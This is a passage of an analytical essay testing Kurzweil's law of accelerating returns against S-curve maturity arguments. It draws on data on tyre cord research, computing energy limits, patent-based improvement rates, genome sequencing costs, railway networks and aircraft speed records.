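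Returns to research rise just beyond a barrier, as inventors build up a common stock of knowledge. Later, once inventors have used the best ideas, each further gain costs more. Ayres says that few research managers would dispute this, but admits that figures are surprisingly scarce. Some of the best figures come from the management consultant Richard Foster, who compared spending on rayon cord for tyres with its performance. The last column below converts Foster's figures into the cost of doubling performance at each stage.

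| Research spending on rayon cord | Gain in performance | Cost per doubling at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| First $60 million | 800% | $19 million |
| Next $15 million | 25% | $47 million |
| Last $25 million | 5% | $355 million |

By the end, nylon cord was better than rayon, and polyester was improving quickly. Foster found many cases in which a young technology gained 5 to 20 times as much per unit of research as an established rival near its limits. This is good evidence that individual methods mature. It also supports Kurzweil's belief that funders have good reason to move research money to the next method.

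Ayres's other main example, gasoline refining, is less tidy. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into gasoline cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the yield from a barrel. Three later processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved the fuel's performance by 22, 35 and 25 percent. The improvement per million dollars therefore fell sharply after the first process, held steady at about 3 percentage points for the next two, and then roughly halved. The fuel got no better after 1942, but the method of making it had not matured. By 1955 refiners had more than tripled the gasoline they made per hour of labour and more than quadrupled it per unit of energy.

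Ayres doesn't claim that barriers are permanent. The means of crossing one often come from another field, as when cheap electricity made aluminium plentiful and aluminium made aircraft practical. The theory therefore predicts plateaus but not how long they will last. In 1987 Ayres wrote that nobody had produced a satisfactory program for translating between English and Russian, and that progress in computer chess had slowed. Ten years later a computer beat the world chess champion, and machine translation is now routine. Ayres also wrote that practical fusion power was still several decades away, and nearly forty years later nobody has built a commercial fusion plant.

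### Does growth have to follow an S-curve?

Modis makes the bolder claim that all natural growth follows the logistic law, in which the rate of growth depends on both the level reached and the room left to grow. He uses this law to work out how far away the ceiling is when the curve begins to bend.

If p is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the exponential that matched the S-curve at the start is now above it by

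gap = p/(1 - p)

as a fraction of the present level. Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his figures fit this formula. At the 15 percent gap that Modis considers unmistakable, p is 0.13 and the ceiling is 1/0.13, or nearly eight times the present level, which Modis rounds to seven. He adds that a trend can't have a serious impact on society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling that small is still at the mercy of rabbits. Anything that already looks alarming can therefore grow by a factor of 14 at most, which is far too little for a Singularity.

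The algebra is right, but the logistic law needs support. It has a clear basis for adoption, which slows as the supply of new users runs out, but it is much less obvious why a machine's speed should improve in proportion to the improvement still available. Ayres mentions two attempts to derive such a law for technical knowledge from the number of researchers in a field and the chance that a meeting between them produces something new. Both give S-curves, but they apply to a newly opened area of research and assume its limits. Ayres also concedes that most of the more general S-curve models describe the data without deriving the curve from how people or firms behave.

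Studies of technical performance often find continued exponential improvement rather than maturity. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) uses S-curves for the spread of products and treats improvement in the underlying technology as a separate curve. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a consistent body of evidence shows individual technologies improving exponentially over the long term. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that the rates range from 3.1 to 65 percent a year and stay roughly constant. At 3.1 percent, performance takes about 23 years to double, so customers could easily mistake such a technology for a mature one even though it has no visible ceiling.

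These findings don't prove that the trends will last, and an S-curve far below its ceiling would look the same. But they mean that Modis has assumed the logistic law for performance and not shown it. Forecasters use several other curves, as *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) explains, including a generalized logistic that need not be symmetrical. Its equation is

dX/dt = a × X × (1 - (X/M)^ν)

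where ν controls the shape and ν = 1 gives the ordinary logistic. The gap from the original exponential is then (1 - p^ν)^(-1/ν) - 1. Small changes in shape have a dramatic effect on Modis's result.

| Value of ν | Level at which growth is fastest | Level when the gap is 15% | Ceiling compared with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% of the ceiling | 0.5% of the ceiling | 219 times |
| 1 | 50% of the ceiling | 13% of the ceiling | 7.7 times |
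| 2 | 58% of the ceiling | 49% of the ceiling | 2 times |

All three curves would look like ordinary S-curves on a graph, but after the same visible bend, performance could double once more or rise two-hundredfold. The historical trajectories that Wagenvoort collected typically grew fastest a little before halfway, which is closer to the first row than to Modis's case. If no bend is visible yet, even the ordinary logistic gives only a minimum distance to the ceiling.

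Modis tries to close this gap with the claim about serious impact, but the seedling is only an analogy and the supporting cases are weak. For Moore's law, he uses Gordon Moore's expectation of three more doublings, which puts the ceiling at eight times the level at the time. This assumes the ceiling that the example is supposed to demonstrate, and transistor counts have since passed it. His evidence from the American economy is stronger. A logistic curve fits its output about three times as well as an exponential does, by a standard measure of error. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, who had called the growth exponential. It shows that growth had slowed, but the height of the ceiling still depends on which S-curve is fitted.

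### Small curves inside large ones

Modis agrees with Kurzweil that one S-curve can follow another, but argues that these component curves add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four spurts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In Modis's scheme, the component curves are largest and slowest around the middle of the large curve, and small and brief near both ends.

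By this reasoning, when product cycles have shrunk to 30 percent of the longest one, the large curve is 87 percent complete. Modis imagines a worker on a loading dock who notices the names on computer boxes changing three times as often as before and concludes that the technology inside is nearly exhausted. Kurzweil takes shrinking intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration, so he would draw the opposite conclusion. Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows, treating XP as the longest-lived version and the midpoint of the curve, but Windows 10 later went even longer without a successor.

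A more basic problem is that Modis drew the scheme by dividing a large S-curve into small ones, so it cannot show that small ones must add up to a large one. Whether they do depends on how much each small curve adds. Gains of 1, 3, 9, 9, 3 and 1 give running totals of 1, 4, 13, 22, 25 and 26, which level off. Gains of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 give totals of 1, 11, 111 and 1,111, which grow almost exponentially. Elements and railways follow the first pattern because the number of stable elements and the area of Italy are limited. To extend the argument to computing, Modis would have to show that new methods are beginning to offer smaller gains than old ones.

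Kurzweil concedes that the envelope has a ceiling but thinks it is too far away to matter this century. Modis's own analysis of world population shows how hard that is to rule out. An S-curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off within this century at under ten billion people. One fitted to the past two thousand years levels off around the year 2700 at 1.75 trillion, more than a hundred times as many. Modis gives the larger figure an uncertainty of up to 75 percent and expects any such growth to be slow, but someone looking only at the twentieth century would not have suspected that a higher ceiling was possible.

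### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) proposed a reason that science itself slows down. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would be especially strong in the study of the brain. It would therefore hold back human-level software, which they believed depended on that study.

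AI Impacts, in its outline of the argument, reports that Allen thought other possible routes, such as copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, would be slow too. But it points out that he gave no measure of how fast the research was moving or how far it had to go. Without one, it is hard to show that slow progress rules out success by 2045.

Kurzweil answered that the brain is less complicated than it looks. In the extracts reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he argues that its design must fit into the genome, which he estimates holds tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, or millions for every byte, so the genome cannot specify them one by one and must reuse the same patterns. Kurzweil estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognizing units, and says that scientists need to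 understand these units and how they connect, not every neuron separately.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, and the genome functions only inside a living cell, whose chemistry a scientist would also have to understand. Kurzweil granted that experience adds a great deal of information to the design, but said that AI systems can also learn from experience.

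That remark has held up better than the rest of the exchange. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain and trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. They translate, write software and prove new mathematical theorems, and engineers built them without a theory of human cognition. The premise that such software would have to wait for brain science was wrong. Kurzweil also overestimated the role of brain science, since he expected detailed study of the brain to guide AI development.

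The more general idea of a complexity brake is still plausible, because further advances in AI could require more and more research. But Allen and Greaves treated understanding as a prerequisite for building, and engineers have often built things without it. People had been using steam engines for more than a century before Carnot explained their limits.

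## The case that information technology is different

Kurzweil often defends a narrower version of the law, covering only the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 article in The Christian Science Monitor, he compared a mobile phone with the $11 million computer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had in 1965. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar bought a billion times as much computing. He expected another billionfold gain within 25 years.

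A billionfold gain takes about 30 doublings. If the first 30 took about 40 years and the next 30 take 25, the average doubling time falls from 16 months to 10, so the narrower law still includes acceleration. But it no longer covers engines, vehicles and buildings, so an airliner that flies no faster than its predecessor isn't evidence against it. Someone can accept everything Ayres wrote about steel and tyre cord and still expect computing to keep improving.

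*What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, makes the case more modestly. It accepts that exponential growth can't go on forever, but points out that the information industry had found a way around every barrier for a hundred years. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't explain why computing should keep improving for longer than steel did, a difference usually attributed to physics.

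### Moving bodies and storing bits

A bit, the smallest unit of information, has no fixed size or mass. A hole in a card, a magnetized patch on a disk and a small electric charge in a chip can all store the same bit. Engineers can therefore make storage smaller and lighter, whereas they can't make a train's passengers lighter. A punched card weighed about 2.4 grams and held 80 characters, so storing a terabyte would take about 30,000 tonnes of cards. A modern memory card with that capacity weighs less than a gram.

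In an old joke, which appears on a Brown University lecture slide (2005), cars have improved as fast as computers for thirty years. A car is now the size of a toaster, costs $200, travels at 100,000 miles per hour and gets 150,000 miles to the gallon. Real cars can't shrink that much because they have to carry people. Even if the car weighed nothing and had a perfect engine, accelerating a 70-kilogram passenger to 100,000 miles per hour would take the energy in about 580 gallons of gasoline.

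Computing has physical limits too, but they are further away. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the disorder that the bit loses has to go into its surroundings. The minimum is

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

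Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit arithmetic operations per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases about a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for roughly eighteen doublings in energy efficiency. Later chips have achieved only a few of these.

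Chips can't use all of that room, because near Landauer's limit random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits. A reliable chip of the ordinary kind needs perhaps fifty to a hundred times as much energy as the limit, which removes about six doublings and leaves about twelve. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would use up those twelve in about 25 years, whereas Kurzweil claims that such limits won't matter this century. He could reply that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle go below the limit, but none yet competes with ordinary chips.

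The physical argument therefore supports a long but finite exponential rise in computing. Twelve doublings is still a factor of about 4,000, whereas the steam turbine in the earlier example could improve by less than half.

### Twenty-eight technologies

If only information technology improved exponentially, other technologies should level off or improve by a fixed amount each year. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, tested how well an exponential describes improvement in 28 technological domains. They defined a domain as a group of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. All 28 fit reasonably well, with time accounting for more than 70 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. The measured rates ranged from about 3 to 65 percent a year, and the table shows how rates in that range compound.

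| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Gain in 20 years | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.8-fold | 234 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 87-fold | 31 years |
| 42% | 2.0 years | 1,100-fold | 20 years |
| 65% | 1.4 years | 22,000-fold | 14 years |

At 3 percent a year, performance grows 19-fold in a century. Integrated chips, at about 42 percent, have outdone that within nine years.

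The exponential fits are weaker evidence against maturity than they appear, because a straight line on a logarithmic plot also fits an S-curve well. The hypothetical technology described earlier, with a ceiling of 1,000, has almost stopped improving by year 30, yet a straight line still accounts for about 94 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its performance up to then. Magee and colleagues warn that even their best fits are not perfect exponentials.

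The choice of data also hides plateaus. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee explain in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that long-term rates come only from record-breaking results. A technology that stops improving sets no new records, so its plateau adds no points to the chart and the fitted line describes only the years of growth.

Against those who see S-curves everywhere, Singh and his coauthors argue that several well-known plateaus were temporary or local. Clayton Christensen found that disk drive components stopped improving at particular firms while the technology as a whole kept improving. Rebecca Henderson found that the optical equipment used to print circuits on chips got past its apparent limits. Both examples come from information technology, however, so they don't show that steam engines could have done the same.

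### Why the rates differ

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain why technologies improve exponentially and why their rates of improvement differ. Inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, often from different fields. For example, the Wright brothers recognized from cycling that a pilot would have to balance an aircraft actively, saw how birds use their wing tips to control a roll, and twisted a cardboard box to work out how to warp a wing. The number of possible combinations grows with the stock of ideas, so the stock grows exponentially.

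Basnet and Magee's model resembles Kurzweil's argument that each stage supplies tools for the next, but it applies to every technology. The growth it describes depends on science continuing to supply basic ideas to combine. In the model, technologies improve at different rates because they differ in how easily they can use new ideas and in how much they gain from a change of size.

A new idea is hard to use when changing one part of a design disrupts others. The earlier model of design complexity shows how strong this effect can be. If attempts at innovation grow exponentially at rate K, cost follows

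cost ∝ e^(-K × t/(d × γ))

where d is again the number of parts that each change affects and γ the difficulty of improving one. Suppose K is 40 percent a year and γ is 1. Cost then falls at a rate of 40 percent a year if d is 1, but only 8 percent if d is 5. Both technologies improve exponentially, although the inventors in each are equally busy.

The engineer Daniel Whitney argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that carry information. For example, an electrical source has to match the device it feeds to deliver the most power, so engineers can't redesign one without considering the other. Many mechanical parts also do several jobs at once, since a separate part for each would make the machine too big or heavy. Side effects such as waste heat and corrosion take up more of the designers' time. Chips have these problems too, especially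 heat, but their designers can usually change one block of circuits without rebuilding the rest.

Some technologies improve by getting larger, which limits how long they can keep improving. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cut costs by about 40 percent, but ten doublings would make the furnace about a thousand times as large. Chips instead improve as their features get smaller. While the scaling rules for transistors still held, shrinking features by just 10 percent a year raised computing power per unit of area by 37 percent a year.

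The speed at which information technology improves is therefore a matter of degree. Its parts interact less than those of other technologies and it gains more from a change in size, but the process of invention is the same. The gains from shrinking also end when features are a few atoms wide.

### Predictions from patents

Twenty-eight domains are a small sample of technology. To cover nearly all of it, Singh and his coauthors sorted more than five million American patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 domains. The patents in each domain share one American and one international patent class. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimated rates of improvement range from 2 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for software that exchanges information. More than 80 percent of domains improve by less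 than 25 percent a year. Most of those that improve faster than integrated chips are software and algorithms.

This is the strongest evidence that information technology is unusual, because patent examiners assigned the inventions to their classes without regard to how fast each field was improving. But the rates are predictions, not measurements. Singh and his coauthors estimated them from each patent's "centrality", meaning how often it lies on a chain of citations linking other patents. A central patent is a kind of junction through which ideas pass from one invention to another. The researchers scaled this measure from 0 to 1 and fitted it to 30 technologies whose performance other studies had measured. Apart from a statistical correction, the resulting formula is

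rate = e^(6.217 × X - 4.974)

where X is the average centrality of a domain's patents. An average of 0.5 gives about 15 percent a year, and 0.7 gives about 54 percent.

In earlier work on the measured technologies, a closely related measure of centrality correlated at 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate. It therefore explained about 64 percent of the variation in that logarithm, which is good for a forecast from citations alone but leaves room for large errors in any one domain. The software results need particular caution because researchers have rarely measured software's performance over long periods, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* acknowledges. The highest predicted rate is more than three times the highest measured one.

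The formula also can't identify mature technologies, although the study can use it to rank technologies by how fast they improve. Because the formula is exponential, it gives a positive rate even to a domain that stopped improving decades ago. If X were zero, the rate would still be 0.7 percent a year.

The percentages are also ambiguous. MIT News gives the rate for integrated chips as 42 percent in its text and 36.5 percent in a caption. The lower figure may be the slope of the natural logarithm of performance, which is how Basnet and Magee define an annual rate. A slope of 0.365 equals compound growth of 44 percent a year. The difference is small for slow technologies but large for the fastest ones. At a rate of 216 percent, performance roughly triples every year if the rate is compound, but is multiplied by almost nine if the rate is a logarithmic slope.

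Whichever convention applies, the chart of predicted rates has a tall peak at the slow end and a long tail of faster domains, rather than two separate groups. That fits a difference of degree between information technology and other technologies, although a large enough difference of degree can matter as much as one of kind. For example, a technology that improves 3 percent a year may become obsolete before it has improved tenfold.

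### Doubling times that shrink

Kurzweil's claim requires the rate of exponential growth to rise, not just hold steady. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, looked for a rising rate in six series covering data storage, transmission and calculation, both in absolute terms and per dollar or unit of volume. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data begin with punched cards and the calculation data with mechanical calculators.

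They fitted a family of curves,

y(t) = (1 + λ × (α + β × t))^(1/λ)

which includes ordinary exponential growth as the special case where λ approaches zero. The percentage growth rate is

β / (1 + λ × (α + β × t))

If λ is negative, the denominator shrinks over time and the growth rate rises. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time. When one machine is unusually good for its date, others from around the same time tend to be too. The researchers allowed for this correlation, whereas a simpler analysis would have treated each machine as independent evidence.

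This confirms an important part of Kurzweil's case with better statistics than his chart. It is also consistent with the exponential fits that Magee's group found, since a curve that bends gently over a century on a logarithmic plot can look almost straight over a few decades.

The finding doesn't establish that the acceleration will continue. With a negative λ, performance becomes infinite on a finite date, which is impossible, so this curve must break down at some point. Nagy and colleagues therefore also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials with one change in growth rate between them. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the original curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve fits best.

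If a double exponential is right, doubling times should keep shrinking, whereas if two exponentials are right, improvement in information technology sped up once and has continued at a steady rate since. The economist William Nordhaus saw a break of this kind in computer speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they leave out most of computing's record since Kurzweil's 2001 essay.

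Acceleration may not be unique to information technology either. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) found a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms over about 800 years, from bows to modern rifles. But projectile energy, an obvious measure of a weapon, shows no such trend. It appears only in a composite measure, whose formula the study derived from the same historical data. The trend is weak evidence for a general law, because searching enough combinations of features can turn up one that rises smoothly.

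### What counts as information technology

The narrower law is only useful if people can tell which technologies it covers. Kurzweil has drawn the boundary very broadly. In a talk published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he saw similar growth in any technology, "particularly in ones that have any relationship to information". Edge's *The Singularity* lists genetic scanning, miniaturization and the reverse engineering of the brain among the trends he had modelled. By 2008 he was calling nanotechnology an information technology and expected its capability to double about every year. He extended the forecast to solar power because he expected nanotechnology to improve solar panels.

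Almost every industry involves information in some way. A modern car contains dozens of computers, and engineers use computers to design its engine. If a technology counts as information technology only while it is improving quickly, no evidence could contradict the law.

The physical argument offers a better test, because anyone can apply it before seeing how fast a technology improves. The test is whether the same job can be done with ever less matter and energy. Memory chips pass easily, but solar panels fail because their job is to deliver energy. Full sunlight brings about 1,000 watts to each square metre of ground, so a panel that converts 20 percent of it could improve at most fivefold, or a little over two doublings. Panel prices can fall far more than fivefold, and have done so since 2008, but cheaper manufacturing doesn't make solar power an information technology. Kurzweil also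 relied on the wrong quantity when he noted that solar generation was doubling every two years, since that growth mainly shows how many panels people were installing.

DNA sequencing, which determines the order of the chemical "letters" in a genome, is a fairer test because it lies near the boundary between information technology and other technologies. Its product is data, and the molecules it reads are tiny. But a laboratory still has to prepare samples, buy chemicals and run expensive machines.

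### The cost of reading a genome

Kurzweil often cited the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. Halfway through the project's planned fifteen years, researchers had sequenced 1 percent of the genome. The amount was doubling every year, so seven more doublings would take them past 100 percent. They finished two years early. Some of that growth came from expanding the project, so the cost of sequencing a genome is a better measure of the technology.

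The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked this cost at the laboratories it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, the cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to around $500 in May 2022. It halved every 1.2 years on average, much faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law and close to Kurzweil's yearly doubling, but the pace of decline was very uneven.

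| Period | Cost of a genome | Approximate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | $95 million to $14 million | 1.8 years |
| During 2008 | $3 million to $750,000 | 5 months or less |
| 2008 to April 2012 | $750,000 to $5,900 | 6 months |
| April 2012 to mid-2015 | $5,900 to $4,000 | 6 years |
| Second half of 2015 | $4,000 to $1,500 | 4 months |
| Late 2015 to May 2022 | $1,500 to $525 | 4 years |

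The collapse in 2008 followed a change of paradigm. Laboratories replaced a method that read stretches of 500 to 600 letters with machines that read much shorter stretches but processed enormous numbers of them at once. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the newer machines had to cover each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six, but they were still far cheaper. As Kurzweil would predict, progress sped up when a successor took over.

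Then the cost stopped falling. Between April and October 2012 it rose 12 percent, to $6,618, according to The Scientist's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*. The biologist Neil Hall pointed to a possible lack of demand, arguing at the time that "no new doors will be opened by cheaper, faster sequencing" and that new ideas would matter more. The cost fell sharply again in 2015, but over the decade from April 2012 it halved about every three years, more slowly than Moore's law.

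The official series has not continued since 2022, the last year in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, so later figures come mostly from companies that sell sequencing machines. Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing* dates the first genome under $100 to 2023, on a very large machine from the Chinese company MGI, and puts the cost on a leading machine from the American company Illumina at about $200 in 2024. Ultima Genomics (2025) advertised an $80 genome in February 2025, and Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised a $60 genome in October 2026. At the pace of those two announcements, the cost would halve about every four years.

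If the cost of sequencing had halved every year from 2001, it would have fallen to about $57 by May 2022 and to less than $3 by October 2026. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would still have been about $16,000 in 2026. Sequencing has therefore improved much faster than Moore's law over the full period, but it has fallen well behind Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

Advertised sequencing costs can leave out large expenses. *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome* recounts that when Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in 2014, a customer first had to spend $10 million on equipment, and the figure excluded overheads such as electricity. NHGRI's figures include labour, chemicals and machines but leave out most of the cost of analysing the data.

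The cost also depends on the quality of the genome. The cheap ones are drafts, which laboratories check against an existing reference genome. Reconstructing both sets of a person's chromosomes from end to end costs about $5,000, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *科學家重建首個活人完整基因組* (2026). The report compares this with about $5 billion in today's money for the Human Genome Project, nearly a million times as much, but that budget paid for much more than sequencing. NHGRI estimated that a second genome of reference quality would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Compared with that estimate, the cost has fallen ten-thousandfold, halving every 1.7 years, and the product is more complete. PacBio (2025), whose machines read long stretches of DNA, promised its most complete view of a genome for less than $300, but only to customers working at scale.

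Customers pay far more than the lowest advertised cost of sequencing. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-quality genome for $599, about ten times the figure Ultima announced two months later. The price covers interpretation as well as sequencing. If sequencing became free and the company passed on a saving of $60, the customer would still pay $539.

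## Railways, aircraft and other technologies that stopped improving

Railways and aircraft are the usual examples of mature technologies. If Kurzweil's law holds for technology in general, successors should have restarted progress soon after each levelled off. If maturity is final, both should have stayed at roughly the same level. The answer is different for network size, vehicle speed, cost and safety.

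### The growth and decline of railway networks

In *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, Grübler (1990) fitted S-curves to the length of the railway network in several countries. The third column below gives the time each network took to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling.

| Network | Fastest growth | Years from 10% to 90% | Greatest length | Length in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1891 | 55 | 483,000 km in 1929 | 288,000 km |
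| Britain | 1858 | 57 | 32,800 km in 1928 | 16,700 km |
| France | 1876 | 47 | 42,600 km in 1933 | 34,600 km |
| Soviet Union, second wave | 1949 | 44 | still growing in 1986 | 145,600 km |
| World | 1893 | 57 | about 1.3 million km from the 1930s | about 1.3 million km |

The time a logistic curve takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its limit equals ln 81 divided by its steepness a. The American railway network took 55 years, which gives a steepness of about 0.08 and an initial doubling time of 8.6 years. If the network had kept doubling at that rate from 1870, the United States would have had about 9.5 million km of railway by 1929, or more than a kilometre for every square kilometre of land. The real network was about a twentieth of that length in 1929 and never grew longer.

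The choice of S-curve mattered even at that late stage. Grübler's logistic fits to American data up to 1920 predicted a maximum of between 309,000 and 333,000 miles, compared with an actual maximum of 300,000. Another common S-curve, the Gompertz, predicted 496,000. In Britain, however, the Gompertz prediction was within about 3 percent of the actual maximum.

Railway networks in most industrial countries reached their greatest length around 1930, whether construction had started in the 1820s or decades later. Grübler thinks the railways had used up their potential, since they already carried 80 to 90 percent of all traffic. Grübler doesn't attribute the halt to cars, because until the late 1930s they mainly replaced horses and took people to and from stations. This explanation works less well for the United States, which by 1930 had 23 million cars, about one for every five people. The Depression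 also cut investment in many countries at once, which probably helps explain why their networks stopped growing at about the same time.

After their initial growth ended, national railway networks developed very differently. Britain closed half of its network, about as quickly as it had built it. The United States closed about 40 percent, more slowly than it had built it, and Austria kept almost all of its network. The Soviet Union doubled the network it had inherited, following a second S-curve. A network's growth curve therefore could not be used to predict whether it would later shrink, stay the same or grow again.

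Grübler thought developing countries were unlikely to build railways as densely as the industrial countries had. China has since more than doubled its network, to over 160,000 km, but it still has only about 1.7 km of railway per 100 square kilometres, compared with 4.3 km in the United States in 1925.

Kurzweil would look at transport as a whole, where new networks did succeed old ones. American canals peaked at about 4,000 miles and railways at 300,000, and surfaced roads had reached 3.5 million by 1985. But the successors did not come any faster. Canals grew fastest in 1835, railways in 1891 and surfaced roads in 1951, so the gaps were 56 and 60 years. According to Grübler's *Time for a Change*, canals took 31 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of their ceiling, railways 55 and roads 64. Larger networks take longer to build, but these figures don't support Kurzweil's claim that paradigm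 shifts keep speeding up.

Length also doesn't reflect changes in what railways are for. Italy is Modis's example of growth in three waves, and some of the later lines there were built for speed. Chitti's *Italian Direttissime as paleo high speed lines* explains that Italy's first network connected isolated lines from before unification. Between the 1910s and the 1980s, the country added three faster lines along the route from Milan to Naples, which already had trains.

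### Faster trains on shorter networks

Engineers kept improving trains after the networks stopped growing. In the United States, diesel locomotives replaced most steam locomotives within a dozen years around 1950, two decades after the network's peak. Other countries switched about ten years later. Grübler concludes that a lack of innovation did not cause the railways' decline.

Train speeds have kept rising too, though more slowly. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, gives 29 miles per hour for Stephenson's Rocket in 1829 and 130.6 for a German electric railcar in 1903, so the record doubled about every 34 years. In 2007 a French train reached 357 miles per hour on ordinary steel rails, a rate of one doubling every 72 years since 1903. Passenger service took much longer to reach such speeds. Trains on Japan's first high-speed line, which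 opened in 1964, ran at about 130 miles per hour, the record speed 61 years earlier.

Air resistance is one reason for the slowdown. The power needed to overcome it rises with the cube of speed, so a train going twice as fast needs about eight times the power. Magnetically levitated trains do away with wheels but still have to push through the air. Japan's reached 375 miles per hour in 2015, only 5 percent more than the French train. Fast trains also need straight track, and building a new line through a populated country is expensive.

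High-speed rail has revived train travel on some routes. According to Germanwatch's *Future of Rail*, fast trains compete strongly with aircraft up to about 600 km, and between Paris and Brussels, 310 km apart, rail's market share was ten times that of air. But because high-speed lines cost so much, Germanwatch expected them only to supplement ordinary ones. Around 1990, nearly a decade after France opened its first high-speed line, such trains carried little more than 1 percent of the country's passenger traffic, measured by distance travelled.

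In most of Europe, new lines have not made up for closures. According to Eurostat figures reported by idealista, the European Union's network shrank by 8.7 percent between 1990 and 2024, while the electrified share rose from 39.9 to 57.6 percent. In China, however, high-speed rail restarted railway growth, with more than 45,000 km of new line.

Locomotive pull levelled off much later than network length. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) uses data on average locomotive pull from 1904 to 1967, in which pull stops rising in 1955. By then, American railways had replaced most of their steam engines with diesels. One driver can control several diesels coupled together, so railways could haul heavier trains by adding locomotives and had less reason to make each one stronger. The levelling-off was temporary, as later freight locomotives pull much harder.

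Costs fell slowly even in the railways' best years. Between 1845 and 1913, charges dropped by 25 percent in Germany, 30 percent in Belgium and 50 percent in France, or one halving in 68 years. Grübler adds that railways later fell behind road transport because their productivity grew more slowly.

### The end of the race for speed

For sixty years, aircraft speed looked like a good example of Kurzweil's law. In Lienhard's data, it doubled about every nine years. The Wright brothers flew at 39.5 miles per hour in 1905, and a propeller seaplane reached 407 in 1931. A German jet fighter reached 585 in 1944, and a Lockheed jet reached 2,070 in 1965. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew at 4,520 miles per hour in 1967.

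Some of the progress came in jumps. The British Fairey Delta 2 raised the official air speed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour in 1956. Grace (2020), who studied 37 technological trends for AI Impacts, estimates that this equalled 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. American rocket planes had already flown faster, but they did not qualify for the official record because a larger aircraft carried them into the air.

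Aircraft speed records then stopped rising. Nobody has flown a powered aeroplane faster than the X-15 did in 1967, and the jet record of 2,193 miles per hour dates from 1976. If speed had kept rising tenfold every thirty years after 1965, an aircraft in 2026 would fly at about 228,000 miles per hour, nine times the speed needed to escape the Earth. In 1979, Lienhard doubted that anyone had much reason to go faster, because travel time had come to depend on starting, stopping and turning.

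Aircraft speeds stopped rising for other reasons too. At three times the speed of sound, friction and compression of the air heat an aircraft's skin to hundreds of degrees. The jet that set the 1976 record was a spy plane, and satellites took over much of its work, so that work no longer required a faster aircraft. A new technology sometimes removes the reason to keep improving an older one by meeting the same need.

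Grübler explains the limit for airliners in terms of productivity, the number of passengers multiplied by speed. The DC-3 of the 1930s carried 21 passengers at 350 km per hour, or about 7,400 passenger-kilometres per hour. The Boeing 747 could carry up to 500 passengers at around 1,000 km per hour, or about 500,000 passenger-kilometres per hour. Concorde flew more than twice as fast but had only about 100 seats, so its productivity was less than half that of the 747. Grübler calculates that Concorde would have needed about 250 seats to match the 747.

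Concorde was noisy and expensive to run. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the routes it might have served. Its operators retired it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000, weak demand and rising maintenance costs. A flight between London and New York now takes about twice as long as it did on Concorde, so the top speed available to passengers has fallen. Boom, an American company, flew a small supersonic demonstrator in 2025, but no supersonic airliner is in service.

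### Where the ceilings were

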